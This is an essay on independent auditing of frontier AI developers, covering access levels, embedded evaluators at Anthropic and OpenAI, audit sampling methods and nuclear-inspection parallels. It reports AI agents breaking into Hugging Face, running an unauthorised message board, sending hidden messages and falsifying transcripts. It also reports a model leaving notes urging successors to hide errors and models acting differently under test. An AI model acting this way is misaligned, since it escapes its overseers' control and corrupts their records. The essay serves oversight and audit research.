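| AAL-4, very high | All company activities, including hardware and physical sites | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent audit teams | Continuous | Finds deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, but could miss a completely new trick |

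The largest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes most company statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor uses the company's documents to save time but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers directly, much as the FTC's 2019 order required of Facebook's assessors. The AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's tests and compares the statistical behaviour of the model it examined with that of the released model, which could reveal changes made after the audit.

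Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the best available at the time. They don't yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone, though they think the US and China might one day need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

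Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. If AAL-2 costs about $1 million, money isn't the main obstacle. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would collect at least ten times that amount from each large developer every year.

The level numbers in the two schemes don't correspond. An auditor could have complete access to one model for six weeks, which would meet the model and time requirements of Access Level 3, and still learn nothing about the company's other models, so its conclusion about the company would deserve only limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues also include the raw scores behind a model's answers in AAL-1, but Charnock and colleagues reserve them for Access Level 2. A developer that advertises a "level 2 audit" should therefore say which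 scheme it means.

### Time as a form of access

An auditor that has a model for only a few days can't make much use of deep access to it. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents are less useful when the auditor has no time to study them. But deeper access to the model can partly make up for a short test, since an auditor who can see the probabilities behind its answers gets more precise results from fewer attempts.

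In one to three weeks, auditors can run existing tests and simple attacks, which often find only obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong. This can make a model look safer than it is. If an AI agent fails a laboratory-planning task because the auditor's software gave it a broken tool, the low score doesn't measure the model's ability. An auditor with another week could repair the tool and rerun the task.

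Shortening an audit also cuts testing time disproportionately, because some tasks take the same time however long the audit lasts. Suppose an auditor needs three days to connect its software and write up the results. It can test for 17 days in a 20-day audit, but for only one day in a four-day audit. The shorter audit is a fifth as long but has a seventeenth of the testing time. Extra staff can run more tests at once, but they still have to wait for the results of one test before using them to design the next.

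Auditors also need notice so that they can prepare. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside auditors often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He expects the problem to get worse.

One drawback of a longer audit is that a model can change a lot in the 20 business days before release, so an auditor that starts early may test something quite different from the final product. If it waits for the final version, it may have only days left. The developer could provide an early version for the long tests and then the final version for a short second round, in which the auditor repeats the most important tests and attacks the finished safeguards. This would also have helped with GPT-5.5, where the UK institute lacked evidence about the final configuration.

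### AEF-1 and the four days with Astra

The AI Evaluator Forum planned to release its standard, AEF-1, at its launch event, with speakers from auditing organisations including METR, SecureBio and Transluce. AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. It recommends that auditors also receive background information, such as the instructions the developer has built into the product, details of training, earlier internal test results and known weaknesses.

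The standard also includes a list of disclosure questions. SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has published how it applies each part. Its reports answer questions like these:

- Which versions of the model did the auditor have, with which safeguards and tools, and for how long?
- If the access was insufficient, how did that probably affect the auditor's judgment of the risk?
- Did the developer pay for the work, and does the auditor have other conflicts of interest?
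- Who chose the methods and controlled the analysis and the write-up?
- Which tests did the auditor run, with what settings, and what were the results?
- Did the auditor withhold anything from the public, and does that materially affect the conclusions?

SecureBio also refuses any funding that depends on its results. Staufer, Yang and colleagues had proposed similar disclosure in *Audit Cards* (2025), a reporting template that also asks how much computing power and money the auditor has. These resources matter because an auditor with 20 days and a small computing budget may still be unable to run its longest tests.

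SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days (six calendar days) to assess GPT-6 Astra, instead of the agreed five, although AEF-1 treats 20 as often necessary. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. For the earlier GPT-5.5, it had access from 2 to 9 April 2026 (eight calendar days), with biological content filtering switched off. That was also short, but two assessments are too few to show a trend.

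A reader who knew only that SecureBio had tested Astra could easily have assumed the assessment was complete. The disclosure shows that a test may be missing because there wasn't time to run it, so a missing test shouldn't count in the model's favour. The disclosure doesn't show that Astra is dangerous, that SecureBio's completed tests were wrong, or why OpenAI allowed so little time.

AEF-1 made the shortage visible but couldn't prevent it, because the developer controls the schedule. The requirement for "sufficient" access is also vague, which makes it hard to audit. A stricter standard could forbid auditors to describe a four-day test as an independent evaluation, but small organisations might then have to choose between leaving the standard and losing access. For now, disclosure is more realistic, and it gives other auditors a record to cite when they negotiate with the same developer.

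### Developers' reasons for limiting access

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", but only "where appropriate". In practice, this leaves developers to decide about access, and they have several reasons to be cautious.

Security is the strongest reason to limit auditors' access. A dishonest employee of an auditor could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and leaked notes on how to defeat a model's filters would help criminals. The theft of METR's access key shows that a well-intentioned auditor can also lose control of what a developer has given it.

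Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. An auditor can work through an interface to the developer's servers, so the weights stay on those servers. The developer can issue accounts that expire automatically, show each person only what they need and log every file they open. It can also restrict reading of the most sensitive documents to a supervised room.

These protections can create a new problem. If the developer's records reveal what the auditor is testing, the developer could prepare its next model for the same questions. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. One option is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that can run the auditor's private test on the developer's private model without showing either side the other's material. OpenMined, which develops privacy software,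 has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Enclaves therefore can't yet resolve the security objection for the most advanced models, though the simpler protections can reduce the risk.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's internal design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and an auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Companies considering a merger handle a similar risk with "clean teams", whose members read confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An auditing firm could likewise assign different staff to competing developers. It could also divide one developer's secrets among several specialists, but it would then need a lead auditor who sees enough to notice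 when their findings are inconsistent.

The release schedule is harder to deal with. Longer audits take up engineers' time and may delay a product. A dedicated contact person and standard contract terms would reduce the time both sides spend arranging audits. Charnock and colleagues add that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often choose to have outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because developers have volunteered mainly for short tests with limited access, and a company could value a week of outside testing but still think a month isn't worth the staff time and delay.

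No security technology can remove the commercial cost of waiting. A developer has little reason to accept a delay that its competitors don't face, unless a law or a major customer requires it. Auditors can still make refusing access less attractive. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company denies access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company, as accounting standards already provide. They also propose a fair process for settling disagreements, since some refusals have good reasons. An auditor that had only four days could at least list the claims it had no time to test and state that it reached no conclusion on them.

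## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor who spends months inside a developer can run longer tests than SecureBio could in four days, read internal records, and question the people who trained the model. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such auditors, known as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

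The promises came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI first gave two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site to investigate. Two later visits brought the total to six days. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

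### Negotiations over publication

Before evaluators could start working inside the companies, the two sides had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. In a follow-up Reuters story on CNA, a Singapore news site, an unnamed person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

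Another unnamed source told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Suppose a developer invents a training method that makes its models more capable but their reasoning harder to read. Competitors would want to know about the method, but so would anyone assessing whether the developer can still monitor its models. An auditor can't fully explain the risk without revealing part of the method.

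On 14 October METR published its own proposals. It wanted developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to let auditors disclose redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
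- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public.
- Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR was the only one in this tier in October.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR's six-person team received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

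Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (how Anthropic designs its models) stay off limits. These exclusions could matter because, without customer data, METR may be unable to check how often people misuse Claude. If lawyers lead an investigation into an accident, legal privilege may cover what they learn. A new architecture might also let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would weaken monitoring that relies on reading it.

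Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In an assessment that began separately, METR examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

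SecureBio has weaker rights. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says evaluators need four things, including the freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions. An evaluator that needs approval to publish doesn't have that freedom, so the first tier falls short of Anthropic's own standard.

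Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic. The public has some protection because Anthropic has announced which chapter SecureBio is reviewing, so people would notice if no review appeared.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It compares this to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because Anthropic chose METR and banks don't choose their regulators.

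### The arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded partner was Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The work includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

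It is less clear what Accenture's evaluators will see. In September, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but said that many details were still open and that no standards existed for access or reporting. A month later, only METR had such access, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Comparing a future Accenture report with METR's work will therefore require knowing what access Accenture's evaluators had.

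### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources they can receive depend on what each evaluation needs and include source code, training data, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

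Each assessor has a different job:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
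- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

Outside auditors usually had less access than this. Apollo is to receive relevant datasets rather than the usual broad outline of the training data, along with records of what a model did during training runs and how much reward it received.

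Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the role looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, it would be first-party work if OpenAI controls it. The work may still be valuable, but it shouldn't count as an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

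METR works at both companies, so its access is the most useful for comparing them. At Anthropic, it can examine and publish on the company's risks, incidents and practices. At OpenAI, its first assessment covers a single training run, although METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI had already trusted METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so doubts about METR's competence can't easily explain the narrower scope.

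### METR's and Apollo's terms compared

Among OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, the one with Apollo has the best-known terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* details Apollo's access, and Mowshowitz reproduces Apollo's summary of its publication rights.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
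| Team and duration | Six people, in place by 15 October; Reuters reported no end date | Six people for four months |
| Systems open to it | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Code, data, training records and model checkpoints relevant to four agreed claims |
| Staff it may question | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
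| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and anything OpenAI withholds because sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a risk to intellectual property |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
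| Right to contest redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Anthropic excludes particular kinds of information, while OpenAI mostly lists reasons for withholding something. OpenAI's approach leaves it more discretion, because protecting intellectual property could be a reason to withhold almost any technical document. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it looks bad, but an auditor can't easily check the motive for withholding a document it hasn't seen.

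Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team. That would be justified as a security check, as long as OpenAI doesn't use it to keep out researchers who have criticised the company.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will test four claims about "subversion", its word for a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
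2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo's first report will cover training incentives. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens those that earn the most reward. If a model fakes test results to claim that its code works, and the grading software doesn't detect this and gives it full marks, training will teach it to fake them. Apollo can search the training records for cases where deception earned reward. It has good reason to look, because OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

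The second report will cover the other three claims. Tests alone can't settle whether a model is subversive, because a model that behaves well in every test may be harmless or may have recognised the tests. In earlier research, Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

Records of internal use help with this problem because they show how models behave during real work. But Apollo then has to establish that models never attempted subversion, which it can do only if OpenAI's monitoring would have caught an attempt. Suppose models made three independent attempts in a year. If monitoring catches 90 percent of attempts, the chance of missing all three is 0.1 percent. If it catches only 30 percent, the chance is 34 percent, and a record showing no attempts is much weaker evidence that none occurred. The claim about internal use therefore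 depends heavily on the claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable.

As worded, the claims are specific enough to investigate but have no thresholds. A large training run will probably reward some dishonest answers by accident. Before Apollo sees the results, it and OpenAI should agree on how many of these it would take to refute the claim that training did not incentivise subversion. Otherwise they could agree on the facts but disagree on the verdict, as METR and Anthropic did over automated research.

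### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for a week in August. There are three possible outcomes:

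- OpenAI attests that the system was down, and Apollo can publish the fact.
- OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs. It can publish the fact on that evidence.
- OpenAI declines, and Apollo can't get the logs. It can write that OpenAI refused an attestation and that its conclusion about internal use is weaker as a result. It can't publish what the engineer said.

Requiring corroboration is reasonable and good auditing practice. Engineers can be mistaken or have a grudge, and a rumour in an auditor's report could seriously harm a company.

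OpenAI can decline to give an attestation and may also control the evidence that would replace it. It could withhold the logs for security reasons, or because that week falls outside the agreed period. The rule also relies on management's word, a practice that the FTC's 2019 order tried to reduce at Facebook. At OpenAI, an attestation can make an employee's statement publishable, even though the employee may know more about the matter than the manager who approves it.

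To ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only a few people knew about a failure, OpenAI might guess who had told Apollo. Engineers who realise this may say less. The private interviews that METR proposed would help only if the auditor could raise what it heard with the company without exposing its source.

Apollo's right to report a refusal is the best part of the rule. If OpenAI refused on an important point, journalists and regulators would probably ask why. OpenAI will face more scrutiny if Apollo can name the subject as well as the number of refusals.

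### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Many AI safety researchers said OpenAI's terms fell far short of "employee-like access", according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected to the assessors' narrow scopes and said that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. She added that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

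If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Such a list can keep an auditor from learning about a problem even if the company isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose, as an invented example, that five of 200 researchers know about a serious problem. If the company approves 20 of the 200 without regard to what they know, there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five is on the list. If instead anyone may talk to the auditor, and each of the five has a 30 percent chance of raising the problem, the auditor has an 83 percent chance of hearing about it.

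OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can seek statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

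OpenAI's defence shows that the access is substantial, but not that it resembles an employee's. Employees can't open every file either, and a company could fairly keep some secrets from an embedded evaluator, but most employees can ask a colleague a question without getting permission first. On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, while METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer.

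Mowshowitz reaches the same verdict on Altman's promise, though he welcomes the programme and approves of the choice of assessors. He also finds it plausible that OpenAI is meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which require less. He gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily, but the company was under considerable pressure. California's attorney general sued it that same week over what he described as 80 "loss of control" incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

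The dispute had become more bitter in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators and said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. OpenAI denied the link. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

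Korbak knows better than most what outside investigators need, but he also has a personal dispute with the company. His criticism of the access terms doesn't depend on why he lost his job, because anyone can compare those terms with Altman's promise. The reason for the dismissals is much harder to judge from outside. Whatever it was, some of his former colleagues may now hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator.

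### What the evaluators have delivered

By late November, the embedded programmes had produced more agreements than findings. Apollo gave no start date for its four-month pilot, but if it began on the day of OpenAI's announcement, it will end in mid-March 2027. METR's two assessments at OpenAI were also still at the planning stage, and the one on monitoring had only preliminary agreement.

METR's team had its computers and desks at Anthropic by mid-October. METR promised to describe the scope, access and limits of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November, but neither is a good test of the new arrangement. One, a study of research speed, began separately, and the other, a review of the August risk report, continued a series that METR had started before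 its team moved in.

Anthropic has also planned an independent METR review of two incidents involving its models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of narrow tasks. An outside review could show whether that explanation is incomplete, and employee-like access should make it easier to question the people involved.

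Apollo will have far more time than the Hugging Face investigators, who had three people on site for six days, or 18 working days in total. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days. They can read more of the records themselves instead of leaving them to AI agents, though that advantage will shrink if OpenAI takes weeks to approve each document or interview.

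Embedded evaluators will have to find things that a careful reader of documents would miss. METR had already done well with less access. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR pointed out that the company had considered the danger of fully automated research but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. But METR might need to work inside Anthropic to learn about a failed safeguard that nobody wrote down.

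## Methods for checking what was reported and finding what was left out

A developer's report can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true. Auditors therefore need to check both its correctness (whether what it says is true) and its completeness (whether it includes everything it should). Suppose a developer lists 12 safety incidents for the year, and an auditor confirms every detail of all 12. If 15 incidents took place, the list is correct but incomplete, and further checks on those 12 will not reveal the other three.

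An auditor checks a report's correctness by starting from the report and looking for the evidence behind it. To check completeness, the auditor has to start from another source, such as server records or conversations with staff, and see whether the report includes what they find there.

### Checking what the developer reported

Rerunning a test is the most direct check, but the auditor's result will rarely match the developer's exactly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a developer tries an attack on a model's safeguards 100 times and succeeds 30 times, then an auditor repeats the attack 100 times and succeeds 38 times. Chance alone would produce a gap that large almost a quarter of the time. With the same success rates over 1,000 attempts each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The auditor should decide before the rerun how large a gap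 would count as a contradiction.

An auditor can also trace a claim back to the raw records. In the earlier nerve-agent example, the auditor would follow "no successful attacks" from the system card to the manager's summary, then to the test log and the server records. At each step it would note omitted details, such as the language of the attacks or the version of the model. To test completeness, the auditor can work in the opposite direction, picking a failed test from the server records and checking whether it appears in the system card.

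Private interviews help the auditor decide which records to examine. If the auditor asks three engineers separately which tests the team abandoned, and only one mentions a chemical weapons evaluation, the auditor can request the records of that evaluation. The engineer may have misremembered, so the records matter more than the interview. Apollo could use interviews this way at OpenAI even though its terms don't let it publish an employee's unconfirmed statement.

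### What a random sample can show

A large developer's systems produce far more records than anyone can read, so auditors read a sample. If a share q of the records shows a breach, the chance that one random record is clean is 1 − q. The chance that n random records are all clean is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1 percent of the records show a breach, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of those records about 95 percent of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Rarer breaches require much larger samples.

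| Share of records with a breach | Chance of finding one in 100 records | In 300 records | In 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 63 percent | 95 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent | 95 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 3 percent | 26 percent |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. An auditor needs about 300 records whether the developer has 100,000 or 100 million.

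The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every breach it reads. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 300 records falls from 95 to 78 percent. An auditor looking for a single disastrous event among millions of records should search for it directly, for example by looking for unusual transfers of large files, instead of relying on random sampling.

The result also fails if the company picks the records. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records show a breach. The company can hand over 300 of the 9,900 clean ones, and an auditor who applies the formula will be 95 percent confident in a false conclusion. This can happen without dishonesty, because an employee trying to help may choose the best-documented cases, which probably come from the most careful teams.

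A partly random sample can also miss breaches. Suppose all the breaches happened in one week of a 90-day period, and the auditor picks 10 random days and reads 30 records from each. The auditor still reads 300 records but has only a 57 percent chance of picking at least one day from that week. The safest procedure is for the developer to fix the full list of records before the auditor draws at random from the whole list. The back-checks in Gujarat were also random, so auditors couldn't know which of their readings someone would repeat.

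Even a perfectly random sample covers only the records on the list it is drawn from. If the developer left a whole system off that list, auditors have no chance of finding a breach there by sampling.

### Six days with OpenAI's records

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt combined tracing, sampling and interviews over three visits to investigate OpenAI's July 2026 Hugging Face incident. They describe how they did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

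OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from a message board that its AI agents had set up without permission. The entries contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can show how the attack happened, but it tends to miss agents that used the board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out the data's limits in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board, including some transcripts the investigators already had.

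To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If missing agents had written 5 percent of the messages, a sample of 100 would have included at least one of theirs 99.4 percent of the time. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 percent of that activity.

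This was a good test because it compared two kinds of record, but it couldn't detect messages that agents had sent by other routes. The investigators found that some agents had done this, though they believed these were a small minority. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently as experiments.

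The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. On the third visit, they corrected at least one basic mistake that an auditor with only the original two days would have missed. They had thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned that it was an agent's name.

Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so they had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues gave three warnings about the results:

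- The AI agents made mistakes that people didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The investigators expect that other errors remain.
- The AI agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One described plainly deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was deceptive, so the investigators fear that some of their account is too charitable.
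- The AI agents may have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have.

The agents also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check because both it and the records were difficult to interpret. The investigators still argue that they couldn't have done the work in that time without AI, and they are probably right. An auditor could have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI had marked as harmless. If they read 60 and found no mistakes, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the AI was wrong about fewer than 5 percent of the transcripts it had marked as harmless. Using another company's model would reduce the risk of collusion, but OpenAI might not want a competitor's model to read its records.

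OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation of the incident were outside the agreed scope. The investigators disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, shortly before this investigation began, METR had said a full investigation of an incident like this, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

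### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Nuclear inspectors discovered in 1991 how much they could miss by checking only what a country had declared. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country first reports all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that this report is both correct and complete. The agency then keeps accounts for each facility with a calculation called a material balance:

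material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should end the year with 105 kilograms. If inspectors measure 104.6, then 0.4 kilograms is unaccounted for. Measurements are never exact, so a small gap is normal, but a large one suggests that someone has taken material. Uranium that the country never declared doesn't enter the calculation, so the accounts can balance even if an undeclared second plant is operating elsewhere.

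The countries that drafted the standard inspection agreement rejected a proposal to limit inspections to declared material, but inspectors spent the next two decades mostly checking declared material at declared sites. They also judged each facility separately instead of examining a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

Iraq signed its agreement in 1972. UK Foreign Secretary Douglas Hurd later gave Parliament a list of the facilities Iraq had declared, including two research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected the declared facilities there twice a year. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to accept far more intrusive inspections. Dimitri Perricos, who led an inspection team, said that earlier inspectors had seen only "three or four buildings" at a very large site. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying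 that Iraq did most of its secret development work in a part of Tuwaitha that those inspectors had never visited.

The old accounting had worked fairly well for its intended purpose. Iraq had planned a crash programme to make a bomb from inspected reactor fuel, but according to an IAEA report this would have been easy to detect, and Iraq never diverted the fuel. But in 1991 Australia's delegate told the IAEA board that inspectors had found evidence of undeclared plutonium production and separation inside declared, inspected facilities.

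Much of the evidence came from outside Iraq's reports. Overhead images from other governments led inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq had moved equipment from another site. Iraq obstructed the inspectors and then, in July 1991, declared enrichment work it had concealed. It denied any work on weapons until that October, during the seventh inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq released considerably more information after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995.

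*Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, reported 573 inspections and 5,057 person-days of work by July 1997, excluding routine monitoring. The three investigators at OpenAI had 18 person-days. The comparison gives some idea of how much work a search for hidden activity can take, although a national weapons programme is much larger than one incident at a company. In an account published by SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, one participant in the Iraq inspections advised inspectors to preserve evidence and warned that inspection rights are hard to recover once given up. AI auditors who accept narrow terms in their first contracts run the same risk.

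### What inspectors gained after Iraq

The IAEA began to evaluate each country as a whole and to compare the country's reports with other information. In May 1997 the IAEA board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors extra legal powers in countries that accept it. These countries must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, nuclear research that doesn't involve nuclear material, and a description of every building on a nuclear site.

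Inspectors can ask to visit these additional places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also wipe surfaces for tiny particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. Removing every particle is much harder than removing equipment, which a country can do in a day.

The more a country declares, the more chances inspectors have to find a contradiction. A country that hides a plant also has to hide the plant's staff, its electricity supply and the purchase of its parts. Contradictions could lead to action even before the Protocol existed. In 1993 the IAEA found inconsistencies in North Korea's first report and asked to see two more sites. When North Korea refused, the agency's board declared that it could not verify the country's compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

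The compute accounting that Brundage and colleagues suggest for AI would work much like a material balance. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If its records account for 2.85 million, the remaining 150,000 equal 5,000 chips working all month. Some chips would have been idle or under repair, but the auditor would know how much chip time still needed explaining. The calculation would miss chips that the developer had rented elsewhere and not declared, so the auditor would also need purchase records, cloud contracts and visits at short notice. Brundage and colleagues reserve such visits for the highest of their AI Assurance Levels.

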